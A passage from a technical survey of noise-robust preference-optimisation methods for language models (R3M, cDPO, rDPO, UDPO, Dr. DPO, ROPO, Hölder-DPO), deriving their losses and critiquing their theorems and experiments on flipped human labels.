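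To check the outlier terms, the researchers asked Claude 3 whether it agreed with a sample of the human labels. It agreed less often with labels that had a positive outlier term. This suggests that these labels were unusual, but not necessarily wrong.

### Rare labels are not always wrong

R3M assumes that rare labels the model can't explain are probably mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues extend this reasoning to rewards that change abruptly in some situations. They suggest that R3M can treat data from those situations as outliers, which improves learning everywhere else but not there. That may be a good trade for a robot's running gait. For a chatbot, the abrupt changes could be important exceptions, such as a request that looks like many harmless ones but should be refused. Labels that teach the exception would conflict with the general pattern, so R3M would reduce their influence even though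 the model needs them to learn the exception.

Later researchers question the assumption that errors are rare and scattered. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that the chance of a flip depends on the content of the pair, for example because long responses are harder to judge. They model that dependence directly instead of assuming sparse errors. R3M's theorem requires the share of wrong labels to shrink as the dataset grows, and Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) object in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that this does not happen in real data. They also point out that the ℓ1 penalty biases the estimates, and they replace it with one that stops growing for strongly contradicted labels.

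Luo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any method with one label per pair. Even if we know the true reward difference d, when each label is equally likely to be flipped or not, the best possible guess about whether a given label was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). That is 27% when d is 1, 12% when d is 2 and 2% when d is 4.

Finding every flip in a dataset is harder still. It becomes reliable when all the reward differences are somewhat larger than ln n, which is about 12 for a dataset the size of Anthropic-HH. At that difference, Bradley–Terry annotators would favour the worse response about six times in a million. If a fixed share of the pairs have differences below some constant, the chance that any method identifies exactly the right set of flips goes to zero as the dataset grows. A developer can still find many of the flips on clear pairs, but for close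 calls a single label does not contain enough information to show whether it was flipped, even with a better penalty.

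## Correcting the loss for a known flip rate: cDPO and rDPO

RIME and R3M respond to individual labels that look wrong, whereas cDPO (conservative DPO) and rDPO (robust DPO) apply the same correction to every pair, based on a single flip rate ε. A developer who knows that 10% of labels are flipped can predict the average effect on training and doesn't need to find the flipped ones. The two formulas are similar, but cDPO makes the model less confident than ordinary DPO does, while rDPO makes it more confident.

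### cDPO: smoothing the labels

Label smoothing, a common technique in image classification, treats each label as, say, 90% certain. Mitchell applied this to DPO in a 2023 technical note. If ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) is the ordinary DPO loss at margin m, the cDPO loss is

(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m).

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show how this follows from a model of random flips. If each label is flipped with probability ε, the probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the exact loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so the cDPO loss is an upper bound on the exact loss. The bound is loose when the model is confident. At ε = 0.1 and m = 10, the exact loss is 0.11 and the cDPO loss is 1.0.

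Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the cDPO loss simplifies to

ℓ(m) + εm,

which is the DPO loss plus a penalty on the margin. The pull on a pair drops from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − ε. With ε = 0.1, it reaches zero at a margin of 2.2 and is negative beyond that, so a model that fits every label separately stops at 90% confidence in each. That is reasonable for an isolated label with a 10% chance of being wrong. But when many similar pairs share a margin, the flipped labels among them already hold it down, and smoothing then counts the flips a second time.

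### rDPO: removing the average effect of flips

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that, averaged over random flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. They adapted a technique from classification with noisy labels to get

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The proof that this works takes three steps. Let m be the margin of the pair with its correct label.

1. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the loss is [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).
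2. With probability ε the label is flipped, which swaps m and −m, and the loss is [(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m)] / (1 − 2ε).
3. In the average of the two, the ℓ(−m) terms are −ε(1 − ε) and +ε(1 − ε), which cancel. The ℓ(m) terms add up to [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

The remaining term is ℓ(m), the clean loss. The proof does not rely on any property of the logistic function, so the same correction works for other losses and for separate reward models.

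The rDPO loss also simplifies, to

ℓ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε).

So rDPO rewards the margin that cDPO penalises. The two are easy to confuse. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), for example, prints the cDPO formula, with a plus sign between the two terms, under the name rDPO.

### One pair under each loss

Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B and 10% of their labels are then flipped. The share of labels that favour A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Given enough labels, each loss settles on a different prediction:

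- DPO reproduces the labels and predicts 0.82.
- cDPO mixes in another 10% of flips and predicts 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.
- rDPO inverts the flips and predicts (0.82 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.90.

Given the correct flip rate, cDPO therefore doesn't correct for the noise, and its estimate is further from the truth than that of a method that ignores flips. It still ranks A above B, and its lower confidence may help when data are scarce.

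The exact loss, −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)], also leads to a prediction of 0.90. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reject it because its average over flips differs from the clean DPO loss. That is true, but with the right ε and enough data, both losses lead to the same prediction.

If 82% of people really prefer A and every label is correct, rDPO with ε = 0.1 still predicts that 90% prefer A, because the assumed flip rate alone determines how much of the disagreement counts as error.

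### Correct only on average

rDPO strengthens the influence of flipped labels because its reward for a larger margin adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to the pull of every pair, including the flipped ones. The table shows the pulls when everyone prefers A, the model's score for A is 2 higher than its score for B, and 10% of the labels are flipped. The net pull is 0.9 times the first column minus 0.1 times the second.

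| Loss | Pull of a correct pair | Pull of a flipped pair | Net pull towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.019 |
| cDPO | 0.019 | 0.781 | −0.061 |
| rDPO | 0.244 | 1.006 | 0.119 |
| Exact loss | 0.104 | 0.430 | 0.051 |

With clean labels, DPO's net pull would be 0.119. Flips at rate ε always lower it by ε. rDPO adds an extra pull on every pair in the direction of its label. Because most labels are right, these extra pulls add up to a net ε in the right direction, which brings the net pull back to exactly 0.119.

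This cancellation needs many pairs that share a margin. For a single label, the rDPO loss has no lower bound. At ε = 0.1 it is about −1.25 at a margin of 10 and −12.5 at a margin of 100, so a model can always reduce it by becoming more confident. The DPO loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, but its gradient with respect to the margin shrinks to zero, while the rDPO gradient never falls below 0.125 in magnitude.

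Most preference datasets have one label per pair, and a large network can fit each pair separately. Fully minimising the rDPO loss would then push every margin to infinity in the direction of its label, even when the label is wrong. In practice, training ends long before that, but rDPO depends on early stopping or some other limit on the model.

The correction also makes training noisier. At a margin of 2, flipping one label changes that pair's DPO loss by 2 and its rDPO loss by 2 / (1 − 2ε), which is 2.5 at a flip rate of 10% and 10 at 40%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded without moving the minimum. But this shrinks the signal by the same factor as the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't improve.

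### Setting the flip rate wrong

The next table uses the same pair, with a true preference of 0.90 and a true flip rate of 0.1, but varies the flip rate the developer assumes. At an assumed flip rate of zero, all three losses are ordinary DPO.

| Assumed ε | cDPO | rDPO | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
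| 0.20 | 0.69 | none (aims at 1.03) | 1.00 |

Assuming too low a rate is fairly safe with rDPO, because the prediction lands somewhere between DPO's answer and the correct one. Assuming too high a rate is worse, because rDPO's target exceeds 1 whenever the assumed flip rate is larger than the share of labels for the less popular response, here 18%. At an assumed ε of 0.2, for example, the target is (0.82 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1.03. No probability can exceed 1, so the net pull never drops below 0.03 and the margin grows without limit.

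Clean data can cause the same problem. If 95% of people sincerely prefer A and there are no flips, rDPO with ε = 0.1 aims at 1.06. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, where the reward was linear in fixed features, assuming a positive flip rate on clean labels raised rDPO's relative error to 0.445, compared with 0.162 for DPO. (Relative error is the distance between the learned and true parameters, divided by the size of the true ones.)

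### The guarantee and its price in data

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the gap in expected reward between the rDPO policy and the optimal one is at most of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. This version leaves out several factors that don't depend on ε or n. The result requires the following conditions:

- The policy is log-linear with bounded parameters, and the optimal policy has this form.
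- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model before any flips.
- Each label is flipped independently with the same probability ε, which is below one half and known.
- The model that generated the responses has good coverage. Its responses must vary in every direction of the feature space, and so must the differences between the paired responses in the sample.

Without enough variation in the sample, the bound gains a term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4). For neural networks, the paper bounds the error in the learned parameters, but part of that bound doesn't shrink with more data. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a language model whose layers are all being trained.

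The constants can also be large. One of them, 1/γ, grows exponentially with β times the largest score the policy can give a response. When that product is 1, 1/γ is about 57, and the amount of data required scales with the square of 1/γ.

To keep the bound the same as with clean labels, n has to grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε)².

| Flip rate | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
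| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

At a 40% flip rate, six labels in ten are right and four are wrong, so the right labels outnumber the wrong ones by only two in ten. The table comes from an upper bound, so it can't show that this much data is necessary, but a simple calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose we estimate the share of people who prefer A from repeated labels on one pair, with 40% of the labels flipped. To be as precise as with clean labels, we need 25 times as many if opinion is evenly split, and about 68 times as many if 90% prefer A. We can need far fewer labels if we only want to learn which response is better.

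rDPO may not improve on DPO for ranking. Luo and colleagues separate errors in the direction of the learned parameters, which determines every ranking, from errors in their overall scale. In their simulations with random flips and normally distributed features, DPO and rDPO had the same average error in direction, 0.383 radians. rDPO's relative error was much lower, 0.406 compared with 0.632 for DPO, because it corrected the scale. That correction still matters for a language model trained with a KL penalty.

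### The experiments of 2024

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on IMDb film reviews. They trained GPT-2 large, a small model by current standards, to write positive continuations of a review's first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier's score served as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, then flipped 40% of the labels in a training set of 10,000 pairs. The table gives the mean reward of the generated reviews.

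| Training steps | DPO, clean labels | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

rDPO matched DPO on clean labels without any extra data, so the 25-fold requirement was far too pessimistic here. The task probably suits rDPO unusually well. More positive is always better, so an overconfident model loses nothing, and 10,000 pairs are plenty for learning such a simple preference. The labels were also perfect before the flips, so the experiment contained no close calls or differences of opinion.

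In the same comparison with separate reward models followed by reinforcement learning, the uncorrected reward model led to a mean reward of 0.78, label smoothing to 0.87 and the rDPO correction to 0.94. Smoothing helped here, although it had made DPO worse.

The second test used Anthropic-HH without added flips. The researchers measured how often a judge preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen response, and reported how much this win rate improved over that of the model before preference training.

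| Model and judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, judged by Llama-2-13B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2 7B, judged by GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

rDPO came first and cDPO last with both models, but the paper gives no error bars for these figures. The comparison also favours rDPO slightly. The researchers tried flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4 with rDPO, found that 0.1 worked best, and then used 0.1 for cDPO without tuning it separately.

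A larger test from 2026 confirms the order and shows the correction's limits. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on about 20,000 pairs and gave both cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. They compared each model's responses with those of a DPO model trained on clean labels, so a 50% win rate means the two models are equally good.

| Flipped labels | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
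| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

rDPO recovered about 85% of the loss from flips at a 10% rate, 59% at 20% and 35% at 30%. That is what one would expect if the correction needs more data at higher flip rates and the amount of data stays the same.

### Choosing ε without clean labels

The researchers knew the flip rate in these tests because they had added the flips themselves. For Anthropic-HH, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues picked ε by checking how often each trained model agreed with the labels in part of the test set. Those labels contain errors too, but if the errors are random, the most accurate model still scores highest, because a model that ranks a fraction a of pairs correctly agrees with a fraction ε + (1 − 2ε)a of the noisy labels.

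Held-out accuracy is a poor guide for choosing ε because it depends only on the order of the two responses, whereas ε mainly affects the size of the margin. Several values of ε can give nearly the same accuracy but very different confidence. Ordinary log loss on held-out labels would be worse, because it is lowest when the model predicts the noisy 82% instead of the true 90%, and so favours no correction. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues chose every method's settings using clean validation labels, which real projects seldom have.

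A developer can also choose ε by a rule of thumb. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that values of 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. The lower half of that range is safer for rDPO because overestimating ε can cause runaway margins. If the true flip rate is 10% and a developer sets ε to 0.2, every pair on which more than 87.5% of people agree will have a runaway margin. The 20–40% noise levels that papers often quote would be a poor choice because they measure disagreement rather than error.

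Label smoothing can take its parameter from the model's own predictions. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, group pairs by the model's confidence, track how often its predictions disagree with the labels in each group, and use that rate as the group's smoothing parameter. They justify smoothing as a trade-off that biases each update but makes updates vary less from label to label. This can help when data are scarce, but the bias remains when data are plentiful. Their method turns a true preference of 0.90 into a prediction of 0.82 even if no label is flipped.

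### Losses that tolerate a wrong estimate

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss called UDPO that is meant to work even if the developer overestimates the flip rate. With a = ε / (1 − ε), it is

−log[(e^m + a) / (e^m + 1)].

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − ε turns it into (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). UDPO is therefore the same loss that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had rejected, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. Unlike rDPO, it has a lower bound, and its gradient with respect to m approaches zero for labels that the model strongly contradicts. At ε = 0.1, the magnitude of this gradient never exceeds 0.5.

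Wang and colleagues prove that UDPO keeps the correct optimum whenever the assumed flip rate is at least as high as the true one. But the proof assumes that everyone would choose A if nobody made a mistake. The correct prediction is then 100%, which is also where overestimating the flip rate pushes it. If the true preference is 90%, that push makes the prediction wrong, as the last row of the earlier table shows. If the true flip rate is 10% and the assumed one is 40%, UDPO treats every majority above 62.5% as unanimous. It tolerates an overestimate only in that it still ranks the responses correctly and the push toward 100% gradually weakens.

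They tuned each method and flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in Anthropic-HH and a dataset of Reddit summaries. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average win rate over the model before preference training was 71.4% for DPO, 70.7% for cDPO, 84.7% for rDPO and 85.9% for UDPO. Much of rDPO's lead over DPO may be unrelated to flips. On the summaries without added flips, the win rate was 85.9% for rDPO and 72.2% for DPO, but IPO, which doesn't correct for flips, reached 86.5%. For separate reward models, the rDPO correction raised the average only from 75.5% to 75.7%, while the equivalent of UDPO reached 79.4%.

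Another way to avoid estimating ε is to choose a loss for which it doesn't matter. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which L(m) + L(−m) is always the same constant K, such as L(m) = σ(−m). If labels are flipped at rate ε, the average loss is

(1 − ε)L(m) + ε(K − L(m)) = (1 − 2ε)L(m) + εK.

For any ε below one half, this has the same minimizer as the clean loss. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data covering every possible pair, the resulting reward ranks all responses correctly and the trained policy has a higher expected reward than the reference model. They don't prove that the margins are correct. With L(m) = σ(−m), even a 51% majority sends the margin to infinity, so the method avoids needing the flip rate by not learning how strong a preference is.

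All of these losses still apply one correction to every pair, which is what Xu and colleagues criticise in cDPO and rDPO.

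## Reweighting pairs by how well the model fits them

Reweighting methods use the model's own margin to set each pair's influence on training, so they don't need a flip rate, unlike loss corrections such as rDPO, which treat every pair alike. Dr. DPO, ROPO, Hölder-DPO and wDPO all reduce the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO are closely related at their default settings, and both resist flips by giving up information about how strong a preference is.

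### Capped and vanishing influence

The influence function, a tool from robust statistics, measures how much damage a small amount of bad data does. Suppose a tiny share ε of the pairs is flipped, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that training then produces. The influence is the rate at which θ(ε) moves as ε rises from zero. For a loss averaged over pairs, it equals

−H⁻¹ · g,

where g is the average gradient of the loss on the flipped pairs and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss on the clean ones. H does not depend on the flipped pairs, so their influence grows and shrinks with their pull.

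A loss is redescending if this influence falls to zero as the margin of the flipped label goes to minus infinity. Fujisawa and colleagues use this property as their standard of robustness. DPO doesn't have it, because its influence approaches 1. R3M's influence stays at its cap λ, and those of cDPO and rDPO approach (1 − ε) and (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), respectively. IPO uses a squared error, so its influence grows without limit.

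The next table compares four methods. Each entry is a method's pull at a given margin divided by its pull at m = 0, where a DPO run normally starts.

| Margin m | DPO | ROPO, α = 14 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.96 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

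In the last two columns, a flipped pair pulls exactly as hard as a correct pair from the same comparison. If 10% of labels are flipped, they supply 10% of the total pull no matter how confident the model becomes. Under DPO, the flipped pairs' share grows as the model improves.

A vanishing pull helps only if the model is right about the label. When the model is wrong, a correct label at m = −4 does almost nothing to correct it under Hölder-DPO, while under DPO the label pulls about twice as hard as at the start of training. The influence function also describes the effect of an infinitesimal share of bad data, so by itself it guarantees nothing at a flip rate of 10% or 40%.

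### Dr. DPO favours pairs that already fit

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Dr. DPO, short for Distributionally Robustifying DPO, and presented it at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Its loss is

−β′ · log[average of σ(m)^(1/β′)],

where the average runs over all pairs and β′ is a new setting, separate from DPO's β. Differentiating gives a pair's pull:

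σ(−m) · σ(m)^(1/β′) / [average of σ(m)^(1/β′)].

The first factor is the same as in ordinary DPO. The rest is a weight that is large for pairs the model fits well and small for pairs whose labels disagree with the model's ranking. A smaller β′ makes the weights more unequal, and a very large β′ recovers DPO.

Wu and colleagues derive the Dr. DPO loss from distributionally robust optimization, but they put the log-likelihood where that theory puts the loss. Ordinary worst-case training gives more weight to badly fitted examples. Dr. DPO instead chooses the weights under which the model fits the data best, with a penalty for moving far from the original data. In their two-pair example, the pairs have losses of 0.1 and 1.0. With β′ = 0.1, their weights are about 2 and 0, so the total loss falls from 1.1 to 0.2.

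Wu and colleagues consider any distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the training data, including an ideal one with correct labels. They claim that, with high probability, the loss on it is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes as the number of pairs grows. Because of the reversed direction, this can't be true in general if "loss" means the average DPO loss. The training data are at distance zero, so the bound would have to hold for them too. But in a large dataset split evenly between losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the average loss is 0.55, while the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 0.1 is only 0.17. The inequality does hold for the reweighting that Dr. DPO selects, but that reweighting need not have correct labels.

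At the default β′ = 1, the loss is −log of the average of σ(m). Minimising it is the same as minimising the average of σ(−m), which is one of the symmetric losses from the previous section, so any majority drives the fitted probability to 1. With β′ above 1, the optimal margin is finite. If each comparison has its own margin and a share p of its labels favours A, the optimal margin is

[β′ / (β′ − 1)] · ln[p / (1 − p)].

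Setting β′ = 2 therefore doubles every reward difference that DPO would learn. For a policy this flexible, halving DPO's β has the same effect, so any advantage of Dr. DPO at β′ = 2 must come from limited data or from comparisons that share parameters.

The main experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and Anthropic-HH with random label flips added. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ranks in the labelled order. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen response.

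| Flips added | Measure | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Accuracy | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 20% | Accuracy | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 40% | Accuracy | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| 0% | Win rate | 54.4% | 52.2% | 56.7% |
| 40% | Win rate | 49.0% | 53.5% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO led throughout, and in a separate test with Llama-2 13B it won 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 59.1% for DPO. Its lead in accuracy over DPO was 2.6 points without added flips and 3.6 points at a 40% flip rate, so much of the gain does not depend on the added flips. The researchers attribute the lead on the original data to errors already in it, but a loss that sharpens preferences could also help for other reasons. They ruled out one of these, that Dr. DPO gains by moving further from the reference model, because it moved no further than DPO did at the 40% rate.

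The win rates are harder to trust. Dr. DPO's win rate rose five points when 40% of its labels were flipped, which the theory doesn't predict. Variation between runs or judgements probably explains part of the increase, and the reported figures have no error bars.

### Dr. DPO is redescending after all

Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier DPO variant is redescending, including Dr. DPO. A direct derivation gives the opposite answer for Dr. DPO:

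1. The logarithm is an increasing function, so minimising the Dr. DPO loss means maximising the average of σ(m)^(1/β′).
2. The gradient of that quantity for one pair has size proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′) · σ(−m).
3. By the formula for influence, this is also what determines the influence of a flipped pair.
4. As m goes to minus infinity, σ(−m) approaches 1 and σ(m)^(1/β′) approaches 0. The influence therefore vanishes for every finite β′.

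The appendix to the Hölder-DPO paper starts from the correct gradient, which divides each pair's weight by the average over the whole contaminated dataset. But its Theorem 9 divides by the average over the flipped pairs alone. With one flipped pair, the weight is divided by itself and always equals 1, so the pair contributes as much to the gradient as it does in DPO. The proof that the influence does not vanish depends on this change of divisor. As the share of flipped pairs goes to zero, the contaminated dataset becomes the clean one, so the divisor should be the clean average, which does not shrink when a flipped label becomes more extreme.

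The derivation uses the same technical assumptions as the paper, including bounded gradients of log-probabilities and a clean optimum with positive curvature. It also takes the average over the full dataset. If the code instead averages within each training batch, the weights still cancel whenever every pair in the batch is flipped and equally badly fitted. With a 40% flip rate, all four labels in a batch of four are flipped about 2.6% of the time. Fujisawa and colleagues used batches of four in their dialogue experiments, combining the gradients from eight batches, so this cancellation could have slightly weakened Dr. DPO in their comparison.

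### ROPO adds a filter

ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, combines a milder loss with outright removal of suspicious pairs. Its loss is

[4α / (1 + α)²] · [−log σ(m) + α · σ(−m)].

The first term in the second bracket is the DPO loss, and the second is the symmetric loss that Dr. DPO amounts to at β′ = 1. Liang and colleagues set α to 14, which multiplies the DPO loss by 0.25 and the symmetric loss by 3.5. The pull peaks at 1 near m = 0 and falls to 0.25 for extreme contradictions, so ROPO as a whole is not redescending, although its symmetric part is.

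ROPO alternates between training on the current pairs and dropping the share ρ with the highest loss, 20% by default. Liang and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem in which each pair has a weight between 0 and 1 and the weights must add up to the number of pairs kept. They prove that the best weights are all 0 or 1, with 1 for the lowest-loss pairs. Since neither step can increase the objective, its value converges, but convergence doesn't guarantee that the dropped labels are wrong.

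Two further theorems compare how well the two losses detect flipped pairs. Suppose one pair is labelled correctly and another is flipped, 60% of people truly prefer the better response in each, and the flip rate is 30%. The theorem for the DPO loss guarantees a lower loss on the correct pair if the model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their optimum. For the symmetric loss, they can be up to 50 points away.

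That apparent advantage comes from the two losses having different optima. The best prediction is 54% under DPO and 100% under the symmetric loss, so both conditions require the model to stay above 50%. Both losses also fall steadily as m rises, so for any given model they rank the pairs in the same order, and filtering by either would drop the same ones. The symmetric loss can therefore improve the filter only by training a better model, and it may well do so. On summaries of Reddit posts, injected flips made up 60% of the highest-loss fifth of pairs under ROPO, compared with about 34% under DPO. The theorems also assume that a correct label always favors the more popular response, so they don't cover labels from people who sincerely prefer the other one.

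To avoid losing the prompts it drops, ROPO samples new responses from the model and pairs them with the original two. It always labels the original response as better and keeps the new pair with the lowest loss. This helps as long as the model's responses are worse, which becomes less likely as training improves the model.

Liang and colleagues removed ROPO's components one at a time and tested Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a dialogue dataset. The table gives win rates against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

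| Version | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| With the new loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| New loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Full ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

The loss contributed more than filtering at both flip rates, although the paper describes filtering as the most effective component. At 40%, the loss added 3.7 points and filtering another 1.7, while the new responses slightly lowered the result. Without added flips, the loss did worse than DPO, and the small overall gain came from the new responses.

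ROPO's most striking results are on the Reddit summaries, where its win rate with Llama-2 7B against the dataset's chosen summaries stayed near 79% at every flip rate, while DPO's fell from 57% to 35%. But ROPO already led by 22 points before any flips were added, which is too large a gap to credit to robustness without a similar breakdown by component. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that filtering out a fixed share of the data can remove too much or too little when the flip rate is unknown.

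### Hölder-DPO and its hidden symmetry

Fujisawa and colleagues start from a different observation. Ordinary DPO fits the model to the labels by minimising a KL divergence, which heavily penalises a model for giving a recorded label a very low probability. They replace it with the Hölder divergence, a family that includes less sensitive measures, and choose one called the density power divergence. The loss for each pair is

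−(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ + γ · σ(m)^(1+γ).

The setting γ controls how quickly badly fitted labels lose influence. Since the derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), the pull follows in three steps:

1. Raising m reduces the first term at a rate of γ(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ · (1 − σ(m)).
2. Raising m increases the second term at a rate of γ(1 + γ) · σ(m)^(1+γ) · (1 − σ(m)).
3. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a pull of γ(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ · (1 − σ(m))².

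For any positive γ, the factor σ(m)^γ sends the pull to zero on extreme contradictions, so the loss is redescending. Fujisawa and colleagues prove this assuming that the gradients of log-probabilities are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters. The pull in their theorem has only one factor of 1 − σ(m). The training code adds a second because it approximates part of the divergence.

At the default γ = 2, the Hölder-DPO loss is L(m) = −3σ(m)² + 2σ(m)³. Its pull, 6σ(m)²(1 − σ(m))², is the same at m and −m, and L(m) + L(−m) = −1 at every margin, so the loss is symmetric. It tolerates random flips at any rate below 50%, but it drives the fitted probability of the majority's choice to 1 even when annotators genuinely disagree. The following table shows what a model would learn under each loss with unlimited data, no flips and a separate margin for every comparison.

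| True preference for A | DPO | Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | ROPO loss, α = 14 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1, or Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 58% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 100% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

In practice, training stops before the fitted probability that A is preferred reaches 100%, so the margins can still hold some information about the strength of the preference. At any given margin, Hölder-DPO increases the margin a quarter as fast for a 60% majority as for a 90% majority. But the final margins depend on how long the developer trains as well as on how many people prefer A.

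At γ = 1, the loss is the squared error (1 − σ(m))² minus a constant, and its optimum is exactly p. It preserves the strength of preferences, but like DPO it also fits flipped labels as if they were real preferences. Above γ = 2, the outcome can depend on the starting point, so a model that picks up an early mistake could keep it. For example, with γ = 4 and a 75% majority for A, training pushes the margin the wrong way if the model already scores A more than 0.55 below B.

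Fujisawa and colleagues list the choice of γ and their coarse approximation of the divergence as limitations. The second term of the exact divergence is an integral over every possible preference pair, which they replace with an average over the training pairs. A simpler option is to treat the model as a distribution over the two possible labels for a given pair. The integral then becomes σ(m)^(1+γ) + (1 − σ(m))^(1+γ), which takes no extra effort to compute. With this change, the optimum is p for every positive γ. At γ = 2, the pull becomes proportional to σ(m)(1 − σ(m))², which still vanishes on extreme contradictions.

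A redescending loss can preserve the strength of preferences, but it will then also fit random flips, as DPO does.

### When a flipped label is not improbable

To handle more than a tiny share of flipped labels, Fujisawa and colleagues add the tail contamination assumption. It requires that some setting of the model matches the clean data exactly and that, near this setting, the average of σ(m)^γ over flipped labels is close to zero, which means a good model must assign flipped labels very low probability.

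This assumption fails when the two options have similar rewards. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, some of their labels are then flipped at random, and the trained model estimates the reward difference d correctly. At γ = 2, the average of σ(m)² is p(1 − p) for flipped labels and 1 − 3p(1 − p) for the rest, where p = σ(d).

| Reward difference d | Average of σ(m)² on flipped labels | Average of σ(m)² on unflipped labels |
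|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The assumption is reasonable at d = 4, but at d = 0.5 even a perfect model assigns flipped labels only slightly lower probability than unflipped ones, so weighting pairs by fit barely separates the two.

Rare but correct labels, such as those that teach a chatbot an exception, can lose their influence on training even when flips are improbable, because that assumption covers only flipped labels. If the margin on these labels falls to −4 before the model learns to recognise the exception, their influence drops to about 1/200 of its initial value and may never recover.

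The method can fail on systematic errors even when the assumption holds. The assumption only describes models at or near the true reward, which would assign low probability to the wrong labels. Training starts from zero margins and follows the majority of the labels, so it may never reach such a model.

The same difficulty affects the estimate of the flip rate, a feature that Fujisawa and colleagues advertise as unique to their method. They estimate the share of clean labels as

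(average of σ(m)) · (sum of σ(m)^γ) / (sum of σ(m)^(1+γ)).

This estimate equals the clean share exactly if the model gives every clean label a probability of 1 and every flip a probability of 0. But if a dataset has no flips and every comparison has a true reward difference of 1, Hölder-DPO at its optimum for γ = 2 gives the majority label a probability of 1 in every comparison. The estimate then counts all the genuine minority labels as flips, giving a flip rate of 27%. Hölder-DPO's figure of about 25% for Anthropic-HH therefore doesn't measure how often annotators made mistakes.

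Fujisawa and colleagues openly make a value judgement by assuming that the majority opinion is the target and that minority opinions are noise to filter out. They consider this assumption reasonable for removing toxic content or following instructions, but potentially harmful in deliberative dialogue.

### Hölder-DPO with injected flips

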